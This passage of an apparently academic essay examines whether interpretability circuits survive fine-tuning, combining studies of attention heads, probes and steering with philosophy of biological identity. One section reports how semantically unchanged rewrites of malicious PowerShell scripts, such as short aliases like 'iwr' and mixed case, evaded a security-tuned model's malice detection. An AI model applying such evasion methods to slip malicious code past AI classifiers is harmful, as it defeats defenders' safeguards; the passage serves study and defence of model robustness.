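where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. E is 0 if nothing changed, and close to 1 if the head had no importance before. This would be the right kind of measure, but they computed it from the edges that had survived the cut-off. The head that went from 0.09 to 0.11 therefore had no importance before, and gets an E of about 1. With the full scores, and ignoring the adjustment for the total, it would get 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

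The prompts changed as well. For the base model, the normal prompt contained the opening of a typical base-model answer, and the corrupted prompt contained the opening of a reasoning model's answer. For the reasoning models, the two were swapped. Some heads may therefore be on the second list because they respond to a different opening. Park and colleagues' own results give evidence for this. When they turned off written reasoning in Qwen3-8B, many more heads entered the circuit without any change to the weights.

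The best evidence that the heads were already active comes from tests on the base model, where changing their output would have no effect if they did nothing. Park and colleagues halved the output of the heads that emerged in one GRPO run. The base model's accuracy rose from 56% to 63% on MATH, a set of 500 problems, and from 38.5% to 42.1% on the AMC competition problems, but fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on the harder AIME problems. Setting about five reasoning heads to zero in the base model lowered its AMC accuracy from 38.5% to 35.6%. Doing the same to heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it to 34.2%, so the base model already relied on the supposedly new heads, though less than on its own.

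This doesn't show that those heads were already reasoning. Setting a head to zero also removes whatever it adds on every prompt, which later layers may rely on regardless of the task. Circuit discovery ignores this constant contribution because it scores only what changes between the two prompts. A head could therefore have been useful before training and become sensitive to the problem only afterwards. Park and colleagues chose zeroing partly because replacing outputs with their average barely distinguished between groups of heads. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

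Most of the heads that emerged during SFT were still there at the end, and about half had appeared within the first 100 steps. A noisy search would be unlikely to keep finding the same heads. The heads that emerged during GRPO came and went between checkpoints. Park and colleagues interpret this as exploration by the training method, since the number of active heads rose and fell with the reward. But noise in the search would also make heads with scores near the cut-off appear and disappear. Repeating the search at each checkpoint would show how much of the change is noise.

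To tell a head that training added to the circuit from one it strengthened, a researcher would need to score every head in both models on the same prompts, without a cut-off, and repeat this on resampled prompts to see how much each score varies. If a head's score in the base model is clearly above zero, training strengthened an existing contribution. Chen and colleagues' slope of 1.33 for the heads that carry a user's opinion is a result of this kind.

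If the base score is indistinguishable from zero, the head has gained an effect, either because training changed what the head does or because the head had the ability all along and received no useful input. Running the base version of the head inside the trained model would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it works as well there as the trained version, the change happened elsewhere in the network; otherwise, training changed the head itself.

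## Does resemblance suffice, or must the later circuit descend from the earlier one?

All four criteria compare one state of a network with another, so they give the same result whether the later circuit developed from the earlier one or came from a different model trained from scratch. On a rival view, whether a circuit survives depends on whether the later circuit descends from it, and resemblance is at best evidence of descent.

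Plutarch tells how the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, and how philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone had saved the old planks and built a second ship from them, which would have the original parts but not the unbroken history of the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common answer to such puzzles, that a thing survives changes to its accidental properties but not to its essential ones. To apply this answer to circuits, we would have to say which of a circuit's properties are essential, and the four criteria amount to four proposals.

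In 1922 the psychologist Kurt Lewin suggested tracing a thing's identity through its development instead of its properties. He used the term *genidentity* for the relation between an earlier thing and a later one that developed from it, however much or little they have in common. In *To Be Continued* (2015), Guay and Pradeu stress that a thing can persist in this sense without any permanent core. Pradeu develops the view in a chapter of Nicholson and Dupré's *Everything Flows* (2018). On his account, a thing's identity through time consists in a continuous series of states, and anyone applying the idea must say which states they are following and why.

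Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, so every part of the later model comes by gradual change from some part of the base model, including any circuit that training built from weights that had done nothing useful before. If gradual change were enough to make a later circuit the same as an earlier one, no circuit could ever be new, and we could trace each one back to the random numbers from which pretraining began. Leibniz made a similar objection to Locke, who had defined the identity of a living thing as the continuity of one life. Leibniz argued that continuity isn't enough because there has to be something that continues.

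David Hull, a philosopher of biology whose work Pradeu builds on, argued that an organism can remain the same individual without keeping the same matter or structure. An animal can replace all its matter several times, and a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. An organism's internal organisation may change as long as nothing disrupts it too abruptly. Pradeu adds that the speed of the change matters, not the amount.

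For a circuit, the natural counterpart of internal organisation is the set of causal roles its parts play. On the historical view, a circuit then survived if the network kept running the same algorithm at every stage between the base model and the later one. This applies the role criterion throughout further training, not only to the first and last models.

### Replacing a circuit a little at a time

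The network that returns the larger of two numbers shows what this adds. Suppose the idle unit in slot 2 acquires the same incoming weights as the unit in slot 1. The output doesn't change, because slot 2's outgoing weight is still 0. Training then shifts the work from one unit to the other:

y = b + s · h₁ + (1 − s) · h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the values of the two units, both equal to relu(a − b), and s falls from 1 to 0. On the input (7, 2) both units give 5, so y = 2 + 5s + 5(1 − s) = 7 whatever the value of s. The table also shows what happens if an experimenter sets one of the units to 0.

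| s | Output on (7, 2) | With slot 1 set to 0 | With slot 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3.25 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 5.75 | 3.25 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

By the end, the direct connection from b is the only original part that still affects the output. The old unit still computes relu(a − b), but nothing uses the result, like Hobbes's pile of old planks. The network has run the same algorithm throughout, and there is no point at which the old circuit stopped and a new one started. If we patch both units together, with (3, 5) as the base input and (7, 2) as the source, the output is 5 + 5s + 5(1 − s) = 10 for every s, which is what the algorithm gives.

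Now suppose training first shrinks slot 1's outgoing weight to 0, and only then raises slot 2's from 0 to 1. The output on (7, 2) falls from 7 to 2 and climbs back to 7. The final weights are identical to those from the gradual route, so each of the four criteria gives the same result for both routes. On the historical view, the circuit survived the gradual route, while the interrupted route destroyed it and built another like it.

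Two identical networks could differ in whether they contain the original circuit, even though no experiment on the finished networks could distinguish them. We accept the same thing about paintings, since a perfect copy isn't the original even if no laboratory could tell them apart. Whether this difference matters to someone studying circuits is a harder question, and the answer depends on what they want to know.

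The output is the same for every s, so the training signal doesn't push s along the gradual route or away from it. If the incoming weights stay fixed, weight decay favours sharing the work equally, because s² + (1 − s)² is smallest at s = 0.5. Something similar does happen in real models, though. In Pythia-160M, heads changed function during pretraining while the algorithm for naming the right person stayed the same.

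### Common ancestry and separate origins

Biologists call two traits *homologous* if both come from the same trait in a common ancestor, like the human arm and the bat's wing, and *analogous* if they evolved separately to do similar work, like the wings of birds and insects. Which term applies can depend on how the traits are described. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, because their common ancestor had forelimbs but couldn't fly.

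Circuits in two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can be homologous in this sense, while similar circuits in models trained from separate random initializations are analogous. The classification also depends on how the circuits are described. Suppose a head in the pretrained model attends to repeated words, and two fine-tuned models each come to use it for copying names. The two heads are homologous as heads that attend to repeated words, but analogous as name copiers, because each acquired that function separately.

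Homologous traits can also come to depend on different mechanisms, which biologists call *developmental system drift*. The vulvas of the roundworms *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* develop from corresponding cells, but the two species rely on different chemical signals to start that development. The gradual route in the toy network is a simple version of this, in which the algorithm persists while the hidden units that implement it change.

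Some biologists think that homologous traits nevertheless share a stable core of developmental machinery, called a *character identity mechanism*, whose inputs and effects may vary. If circuits had to keep such a core, the gradual route would count as replacement, because the unit that does the subtraction at the end is not the one that did it at the start. One could reply that the core is the subtraction itself, wherever it happens, but that makes the core a role again. Guay and Pradeu's version of genidentity doesn't require a core, so it treats the gradual route as survival. *Activity, Process, Continuant, Substance, Organism* (Wiggins, 2016) defends lasting things against the proposal to describe biology in terms of processes alone. Wiggins's general position is that what counts as continuing depends on the kind of thing, so a dog persists by keeping up the activity characteristic of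 dogs. Applying this to circuits requires settling what kinds of circuit there are.

Induction heads look like a good candidate for a real kind, and Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, give evidence about why they arise. For each training text, they estimated how much giving it extra weight would change the behaviour of one chosen head. The estimate combines the gradient of the model's error on the text with the gradient of the head's performance as an induction head, and corrects for the curvature of the error around the current weights. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX and strings of gibberish.

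In the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, the texts selected for one induction head had about ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on most other heads. The researchers had a language model extract patterns from these texts and write programs that generated new ones. Adding the generated texts to the training data of four Pythia models, including the first, raised their induction scores by 10% to 16%. The score measures how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The four models were trained separately, so their induction heads are analogous, resembling each other because the same sort of text pushes each model towards the same solution.

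This may not make induction heads a kind that exists independently of our interests. On one popular account, the members of a natural kind share many properties because an underlying mechanism keeps those properties together. But, as Craver argued, convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms are of the same type. The training evidence partly answers this objection. The researchers identified induction heads by what they attend to, then found that the heads also shared influential training texts, a similarity that was not part of the definition. However, the overlap test compared only three induction heads with three others. Induction scores also vary continuously, so researchers still have to choose how high a score makes a head an induction head.

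### Splitting, merging and growth

A base model can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants, and Hull's distinction between ways that organisms divide helps clarify how they relate to it. When a single-celled paramecium splits in two, its organisation breaks up and the original ceases to exist. When a hydrozoan, a relative of jellyfish, grows a bud that breaks away, the parent continues and there is one new individual. Fine-tuning a copy of a model is more like budding, because the base model's weights don't change. One circuit can therefore have many descendants.

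Engineers also combine models, sometimes by averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. This is closer to the fusion of two germ cells, because the result has two parents. Copying a few layers or heads from one model into another, as Gupta and colleagues did, is more like the passing of genes between bacteria, because the copied part has a different history from the network around it. The circuit in the patched model may then descend partly from the recipient's circuit and partly from the donor's, which a yes-or-no answer about survival would leave out.

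Growth is more common in fine-tuning than fusion, and harder to judge. Suppose further training teaches the toy network to return the largest of three numbers. One way to do this is to keep the old circuit and add a step:

m = b + relu(a − b), y = m + relu(c − m).

On (7, 2, 9), m is 7 and y is 7 + 2 = 9. The old circuit is still there, but its answer is now an intermediate result. Another way is

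m = c + relu(b − c), y = a + relu(m − a).

On (7, 2, 9), m is 9 and y is again 7 + 2 = 9. When c is 0 and the other numbers are positive, both networks return the larger of a and b, as the original did. But only the first still contains a unit for the excess of a over b. If we force the unit in the first step to 4 on (3, 5, 0), the first network outputs 9, as the original did when its unit was forced to 4 on (3, 5), while the second outputs 4.

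So in the first network the old circuit has become part of a larger one, and in the second it hasn't, even though both networks could have developed from the original by gradual change. A similar case in biology is rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of legumes and supply the plant with ammonia. Once inside, they change form considerably and become part of a highly organised whole. Pradeu, in Nicholson and Dupré, counts this as the plant taking in another organism, but wouldn't count a microbe that passed through with little effect on either side.

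For a circuit that has grown, the useful test is whether the older part still performs its original function within the larger circuit. The 175-head circuits in the arithmetic models largely pass this test, because the original 72 slots could still do most of the task on their own.

### What would show descent

We can observe a circuit's history only if someone saved the model during training. The public Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 training steps apart. When Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest Pythia models and saved them more often, the main induction head in the smallest one gained its function between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. Checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would show the head only before and after the change. An interruption in the head's development could fall between those checkpoints, and they would look the same as if it had developed gradually.

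More checkpoints don't help if researchers only check that each circuit resembles the next. Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and training replaces one of the original heads between each checkpoint and the next. Neighbouring circuits share 9 of the 11 heads found in either, an overlap of 0.82, which is high by the standards of most studies. After ten steps, the first and last circuits have no heads in common. The circuit could still have survived if its algorithm stayed the same throughout, but the list of heads can't show whether it did. Researchers would have to test the roles of the heads at each checkpoint, as Tigges and colleagues did for the largest steps of one task in pretraining.

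Chen, Luo and Pan removed or duplicated influential texts during training and compared every head's induction score with its score in the unaltered run. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, no score changed by more than about 0.1, and the induction heads remained induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 and the head stopped behaving like an induction head, while other heads became stronger. The researchers describe this as a preliminary sign that a function can move from one head to another in larger models. These results come from pretraining with altered data, not from fine-tuning.

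A more direct test of descent is to disable the circuit in the base model, run the same further training, and see whether the circuit comes back. If it doesn't, and disabling an equal number of random heads instead has no such effect, the later circuit probably depended on the earlier one. If the circuit does come back, the result is harder to interpret. In the toy network, with the circuit intact, the output on (7, 2) is already right, so training has no error to correct. With the circuit disabled, the output is 2, and training builds a replacement to reduce the error of 5. The circuit's return would therefore show that training can build it from scratch, but not that training did so when the old circuit was working.

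None of the fine-tuning studies discussed so far ran this test. The closest evidence comes from experiments that removed training data rather than the circuit itself. Removing the training texts with the most influence on an induction head, at most 10% of the total, delayed the head's development in all four Pythia models, while removing the same number of random texts made little difference. But the induction scores eventually caught up with those in the unaltered run. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during part of the critical period, the smallest model's induction score rose noticeably, so some induction circuit was almost certain to form with data like this.

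Resemblance is weaker evidence of descent when independently trained models often develop the same circuit. If nine out of ten such models develop a certain circuit, finding it in a fine-tuned model is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely if it came from the base model as if it formed afresh. Comparing independently trained models provides this background rate. In He and colleagues' study, for example, each of the five models had exactly one pair of heads that carried the answer, so a similar pair in a sixth model would not be surprising.

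Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of descent than shared function, just as biologists reconstructing ancestry trust shared quirks more than shared useful features. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads. If a one-head circuit formed afresh and were equally likely to land on any of them, it would land on the same head as before once in 144 times. The real chance is higher, because some layers suit a given function better and the starting weights favour some heads, but a repeat is still usually far from certain. An unchanged head number is therefore fairly good evidence that the later circuit came from the earlier one, though it is a weak reason to call them the same algorithm.

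Knowing where a later circuit came from also doesn't tell us what changed it. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that explaining the model before training and again after training doesn't explain why its behaviour changed. They ask researchers to use intermediate checkpoints to find when the change began. They also ask for a *placebo* fine-tune, which is the same training with harmless content, to separate the effect of the content from the drift that any training causes.

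Their main example is a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the starting model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Training on bad advice lowered that rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while the same training on good advice caused no significant change. The activations of the starting model and the model tuned on bad advice differed most in the third-to-last layer. Replacing the tuned model's activations there with the starting model's raised the tuned model's rate by 11.8 points, and the reverse replacement lowered the starting model's rate by 18.3 points.

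This is good evidence that the content of the bad advice caused the shift and that the late layers carry it. It doesn't show when the shift began or identify a circuit in either model, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning altered an existing circuit or built a new one. Looking only at the tuned model would also have hidden some of the changes. Among the 20 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight appeared among the tuned model's 20 most active features.

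### Does it depend on the purpose?

A sceptic could say that none of this needs settling, because "same" means same enough for some purpose, and once we name the purpose we needn't also ask whether the circuit *really* survived. Williams and colleagues give this view some support by pointing out that a mechanism can contain smaller mechanisms, as a neuron's firing contains the opening and closing of its channels, and that no level is more real than the others. Which level matters most depends on what researchers want to do. Pradeu makes a similar point about history, arguing that biologists choose which process to follow according to the question they are working on.

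We can test the reply with the two routes through the toy network. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an old intervention still works on the finished network. The route doesn't matter to her, because the two final networks are identical and so respond the same way to anything she does. If her intervention was to set slot 1 to 0, it now fails in both. The sceptic is right that she doesn't need the circuit's history.

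A developer who finds a harmful behaviour in a model after RL needs to know whether to fix the RL data or the base model. On the interrupted route, the circuit disappeared and later training rebuilt it, so removing the data from that later stage would have left the network without it. On the gradual route, the old unit would have kept producing the behaviour without the later data. The right fix therefore differs even though the finished networks are the same. We can test for this difference in history by rerunning the training without the later data, but not by running the finished model.

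The sceptic can accept this and say that the developer simply has a different purpose, but the purpose settles only which question to ask. Pradeu gives the example of *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt that lives in colonies of genetically identical animals. It is hard to tell by looking whether the individual organism is each small animal or the whole colony. Pradeu follows immune reactions, because he thinks they determine what belongs to an organism. When two colonies touch, each reacts as a whole, and they either fuse their blood vessels or reject each other. Pradeu chose to look at immunity, but the colonies' reactions determined that the colony was the unit.

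## What each verdict allows one to predict

When people ask whether a circuit survived, they usually want to predict something about the later model. An engineer may want to reuse a probe or steering vector fitted on the base model. A tester may want to know whether two models that agree on old inputs will agree on new ones. Someone who has repaired one model by editing it may hope the same kind of edit will repair the other, and a developer who plans more training may want to know whether the circuit will survive it.

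The table shows how far each verdict supports these predictions. Each row assumes that two models pass one criterion, or that one circuit descends from the other, and that we know nothing else about the later model.

| The circuits are the same by, or linked by | Old probes and steering vectors still work | Behaviour on new inputs matches | The same edit works in both models | The circuit lasts through the next round of training |
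|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Probably, if the weights match; a shared list of heads is not enough | No | Usually in the same place and with the same sign, but not the same size | Often for heads, less often for edges |
| Role | No, unless activations can also pass between the models | Yes, as far as the algorithm determines the output | Yes, after finding which parts do the job in the other model | The algorithm may last while its parts change, if training still rewards it |
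| Direction | Yes for probes, with a new threshold; steering needs its own test | No | Yes for a push along the direction, with a new strength; no for edits to weights | Probably through light training |
| Behaviour | No | Only for inputs like the tested ones | No | No |
| Descent | Worth trying first | No | Shows where to try first | No, except as a track record |

### Reusing probes and steering vectors

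Matching directions give the best support for reusing probes and steering vectors, which are themselves directions. For example, the grounding direction that Gupta and Gupta estimated before training still had a strong effect afterwards. But a probe also has a threshold, so an old probe can fail even if its direction hasn't moved. Suppose a probe reports a concept when its reading is above 1, and inputs with the concept typically give 2. If training shifts all activations so that every reading falls by 1.5, those inputs give 0.5 and the probe misses them. A few labelled examples from the later model are enough to reset the threshold.

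Steering is less certain to work, because later layers must respond to the added direction. For backtracking, they did so only after reasoning training. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a more general gap between detection and steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed it.

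They also used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. For example, if the target's own probe is right 90% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, the transferred probe is right 82% to 86% of the time. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, transferred steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes kept of their performance. Both probes and steering vectors should transfer better from a base model to its fine-tuned copy, because the two models share coordinates, but the steering vector is still the one to test first.

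When the weights match, shared parts help predict whether an old probe will still work, because a head with the same output weights still writes along the same directions. A shared list of heads doesn't show that the weights match. The mirrored toy network uses the same hidden unit as the original, but its unit measures how much b exceeds a. A probe that reports "a is larger" whenever the unit is above 0 would be wrong on (3, 5), where the mirrored unit gives 2. The two networks have identical outputs, so matching behaviour doesn't guarantee that an old probe still works either.

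Matching roles fail for a different reason, since in the moved network the algorithm is intact but a probe on slot 1 reads only zeros. The patching between models by Prakash and colleagues gives the missing evidence that the encodings are compatible, because otherwise a tuned head's output could not help the base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates, so descent is a reason to try the old probe before fitting a new one. The old probe may still fail, as the sparse autoencoders did on the first Gemma 2B.

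### Inputs that nobody has tested

Two models that run the same algorithm give the same output wherever that algorithm determines the output. The role criterion is therefore the only one that supports predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and only for inputs that the description of the algorithm covers. "Start from b and add the excess of a" covers every pair of numbers, but "find the repeated name, then copy the other one" doesn't specify what a model does with three names.

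If two models behave the same on a test, one can predict that they will match only on inputs like those in the test, as the models that counted the a's and added 1 showed. Shared parts don't allow even that prediction, since GPT-2 medium kept its toxic neurons through DPO but lost much of its toxic output. Shared directions don't allow it either, since the backtracking direction existed in a model that didn't backtrack when pushed along it. A shared base model is also not enough, because two copies of it can learn different things.

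*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) gives the clearest case of a shared circuit with different behaviour. Fetterman compared how well two models could identify malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language that both system administrators and attackers use. One was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which had extra training on cybersecurity text, and the other was the general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test scripts came in pairs, one malicious and one harmless, that shared suspicious commands, so spotting those commands wasn't enough to tell them apart.

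Both models relied on the early attention head L0H11 and on heads in layer 12, but the strongest layer 12 head was L12H15 in Foundation-Sec and L12H28 in Llama. Patching the route from L0H11 through three layer 12 heads in Foundation-Sec cut the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 1.10 and changed the verdict in 87 of 293 pairs. On a set of 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec was right every time and Llama 95.3% of the time.

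Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly, without changing what they do. Some rewrites replaced a command with its short form, such as `iwr` for `Invoke-WebRequest`. Others mixed upper and lower case or assembled a command's name as the script ran. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, including all four that used `iwr`, while Llama missed none. In the misses that Fetterman examined most closely, the layer 12 heads still carried evidence of malice, but MLP layers reversed its effect before layer 13.

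The misses fall into a few small groups, so we can't use them to estimate how often attackers would succeed. They also depend on the prompt. Telling Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose fixed the `iwr` cases, but it raised the misses from 5 to 12 on one set of 43 scripts with altered capitalization.

It is also unclear which training caused the difference. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, but Foundation-Sec and Instruct were both trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Cybersecurity training may have introduced the weakness, or Meta's instruction training may have removed one that the pretrained model already had. Running the rewritten scripts through the pretrained model would help settle this. Either way, a test of the shared heads would not have predicted the 19 misses.

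### From a preserved circuit to a safer model

Prakash and colleagues argue from their study of box tracking that fine-tuning mainly enhances mechanisms the base model already has. They conclude that developing base models responsibly can greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces new biases or dangerous behaviour.

The argument also relies on dangerous behaviour requiring a mechanism, and on a safe base model containing no such mechanism for fine-tuning to enhance. The second assumption is weak because developers mostly judge safety by behaviour, and a model can behave well while containing a dormant circuit. A tester who checked the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for cue-following only in chat format would have passed the model, yet training on 200 ordinary assistant examples brought the behaviour out.

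Strengthening something harmless can also cause harm. A circuit that recognises malicious scripts isn't dangerous in itself, but Foundation-Sec's associations with particular commands made the model easier to fool. A safety review of the shared heads would have found nothing to remove, whether the weakness came from cybersecurity training or was already in the pretrained model.

The evidence for the first premise is also narrow, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge. They studied one task and three descendants, none of which had trained on that task. Someone who wants a dangerous model would train directly on the dangerous behaviour. That is closer to what Wang and colleagues did with arithmetic, and they found that many more edges changed. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, because some unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning uses heads the base model already had, it is worth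 looking for such heads in the base model as well as testing its answers.

### Making the same edit in both models

*Rewired or Gated?* infers from overlapping heads that tools such as steering, pruning and probing particular heads should carry over from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. None of its experiments calibrates a tool on the base model and applies it unchanged to the tuned one, but its ablations come close to testing this.

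The researchers suppressed the five attention heads that most favour the prompt, called context heads, by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured how often the model still followed a false statement in the prompt, then did the same with the five heads that most favour memory. The table gives the changes in that rate. The share in the fourth column is the third column divided by the second.

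| Model | Rate before | Change without context heads | Share of the rate removed | Change without memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma base | 0.87 | −0.83 | 95% | +0.10 |
| Gemma instruct | 0.37 | −0.34 | 92% | +0.25 |
| Qwen base | 0.65 | −0.41 | 64% | +0.20 |
| Qwen instruct | 0.22 | −0.12 | 55% | +0.15 |
| Llama base | 0.68 | −0.31 | 46% | +0.08 |
| Llama instruct | 0.26 | −0.10 | 38% | +0.04 |

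Suppressing context heads lowered the rate in all six models, while suppressing random late heads changed it by 0.03 or less on average. The sign of the effect therefore carries over from base to instruct models, but using the drop in a base model to predict the drop in its instruct version would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4.

*Rewired or Gated?* explains the smaller drops as a floor effect. The instruct models rarely follow the false statement, so their rate has less room to fall. The fourth column supports this, because the heads removed nearly as large a share of the starting rate after tuning as they did before. Predicting the same proportional drop would have been much more accurate than predicting the same absolute drop, though still slightly too high in every family.

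The memory heads fit this explanation less well. Suppressing them makes a model follow the false statement more often, and the instruct models have more room for that rate to rise, yet in Qwen it rose less after tuning than before. Perhaps the tuned Qwen is so strongly biased toward the memorized answer that suppressing five heads rarely changes its output. In Gemma the rise was larger after tuning, probably because the base model's rate was already 0.87 and could hardly go higher. The effects in Llama are too close to those of suppressing random heads to add much evidence.

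An edit along a direction needs a similar adjustment of strength, because the same push can be too weak in one model and disruptive in another. A shared direction does not guarantee that an edit to the weights will transfer, because two heads can write along the same direction but respond to different inputs. If two models share only an algorithm, we have to make the edit wherever the second model performs the function. Setting slot 1 to 0 disables the original toy network but has no effect on the moved one. Matching outputs do not let us predict the effect of an edit, as forcing the hidden unit of the mirrored toy network showed. If one model was fine-tuned from the other, we can look first at the heads with the same numbers, because fine-tuning usually preserves head numbers.

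Prakash and colleagues suggest that one can also infer from a tuned model's mechanism how the base model attempts tasks it does badly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report supporting evidence in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the same mathematics data. They then took questions from other subjects that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and used a crosscoder to find features more active in the RL model on those questions. Fifty features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger appeared across all five sets of questions.

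Setting these features to zero made the RL models get wrong 14% to 46% of the questions that they had answered correctly and the base models had not. Setting the features to a fixed high value in the base models made them answer 12.5% to 56% of these questions correctly. The largest gains suggest that the base models could use features that RL had made more active. The smallest gains are weak evidence because they are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The base models had also got all these questions wrong, so any disturbance to their answers could only raise the score.

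### Lasting through the next round

Some methods for updating a model depend on this prediction. Engineers find the components that matter for a task and train only those, freezing the rest. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit found before training is a good guide to what training needs to change. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a target task, usually together with a question-answering task on which they wanted to preserve performance, and tracked the target task's circuit at many points during training.

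They used two measures of change. The first starts from the causal effect I of each edge e, which is how far the model's output scores shift when one patches that edge. *Circuit Distance* adds up the changes in these effects over all edges:

CD = Σₑ |Iₑ(before) − Iₑ(after)|

*Circuit Stability* measures how consistent the circuit is within a single model:

CS = average of ρ(s, s′)

Here s and s′ are two random samples, each with 20% of the task's data, and ρ is the correlation between the edge rankings they produce. A large distance with high stability would mean that the model has fully learned the mechanism and moved it to other components. A small distance with low stability would mean that the same components are still changing what they do.

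The distance rose during training even for tasks that the models already did well. On 500 examples per task that Mistral-7B answered correctly before training, the distance for attention components was 0.80–1.06 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.35–1.89 × 10⁻⁵ for tasks on which its accuracy started below 40%. Attention components changed more than MLP components in every task compared except choosing the right pronoun for a name. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between skills, which rely mostly on attention and change easily, and knowledge, which is stored mostly in the MLP layers and changes little.

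The distance doesn't separate moving from strengthening, however. Suppose a circuit has three edges with effects 4, 2 and 1. If training makes each edge 50% stronger, the effects become 6, 3 and 1.5, and the distance is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. If training instead replaces the weakest edge with a new one of the same strength, the distance is only 1 + 1 = 2, even though the circuit has lost an edge. What *Rewired or Gated?* calls gating would therefore count as movement under this distance.

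Sampling noise also adds to the distance. In the comparison of mastered and unmastered tasks, the stability scores for attention were between 0.45 and 0.85, so two samples of the same data often ranked the edges quite differently in an unchanged model. MLP components had higher stability in every task, which may partly explain why they seemed to move less.

The best evidence in *Navigating by Old Maps* comes from a training experiment that doesn't depend on either measure. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic in three ways, updating all components, only the 800 in the circuit, or 800 random ones. Both restricted versions did better than full training, but the circuit did no better than the random set. A circuit taken from the end of an unrestricted training run was a clearly better guide to which components to update, but finding that circuit requires doing the full training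 first.

They think earlier successes with this approach came from tasks that rely on MLP layers. A model trained to forget biological knowledge got 73.6% of the questions wrong when they trained only the circuit, and 71.6% when they trained random components instead. For copying repeated sequences, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The first gap is larger, as they expected, but two points is weak support for such a broad explanation.

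These results seem to conflict with the other 2026 findings, in which the same heads carried grounding, cue-following and answer retrieval before and after training, but the two sets of findings mostly address different questions. A head can remain important to a behaviour without being where training makes its changes. DPO reduced toxicity through small shifts across all the MLP neurons, while the most toxic ones barely changed. Rojas Nunez and colleagues likewise found no sign that SFT or RL mainly changed the heads that had mattered most to their base model. So a list of important heads is a reasonable guide to where to intervene in the finished model, but a poor guide to which weights to train.

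The kind of training also matters, and none of the criteria accounts for it. In the same study, at peak performance on the new task, RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than SFT did. Shi and colleagues found that SFT added many features that seemed to belong only to the tuned model, while RL mostly kept the base model's features. Their crosscoders used the penalty that Minder and colleagues showed can produce false model-specific features, so the difference between SFT and RL is more reliable than either count. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a similar ordering between SFT and DPO, but includes the caveat that nobody has settled how much of the gap between SFT and RL exceeds the variation between training runs.

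How a mechanism got into the model also seems to affect whether it survives further training. Engineers can insert a fact by changing a few weights, and these *knowledge edits* are easy to track because the engineer knows what was inserted. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measured how many edits still worked after fine-tuning on unrelated data. In the worst case, a Llama 2 model with 1,000 edits, the success rate fell from 93% to 50%. In a few cases the rate held steady or rose slightly. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edits last less well than facts learned in pretraining. It suggests that this is because an edit sits in a few layers and relies on a single phrasing of the fact, while pretraining spreads a fact more widely. If so, a small, localized circuit may be more fragile than a diffuse one.

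An algorithm can persist after the components that implement it change, as it did in Pythia-160M, but only while it remains useful on the training data. Directions have lasted well through light training, as the grounding direction did under DPO, but the refusal direction differed more between base and post-trained models. Matching behaviour does not predict what will survive further training, because a model that counts the b's and one that uses a shortcut can get the same test score, and the next round of training may overwrite only the shortcut.

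A circuit's history helps us predict the effect of further training only because we never have a complete description of its present state. For example, a circuit that has survived three rounds of similar training will probably survive a fourth. If we had a complete description, the history would add nothing, because two identical networks stay identical if we train them further on the same examples in the same order.

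### What one must know about the later model first

Biologists face the same problem when they test a chemical on rats to find out whether it harms people. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed such inferences in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with language models in mind. The simplest policy, assuming that a result carries over unless we know of a relevant difference, makes extrapolation easiest when we know least. To do better, we have to show that rats and people are alike in the ways that matter, but if we already knew enough about people to show that, we wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*.

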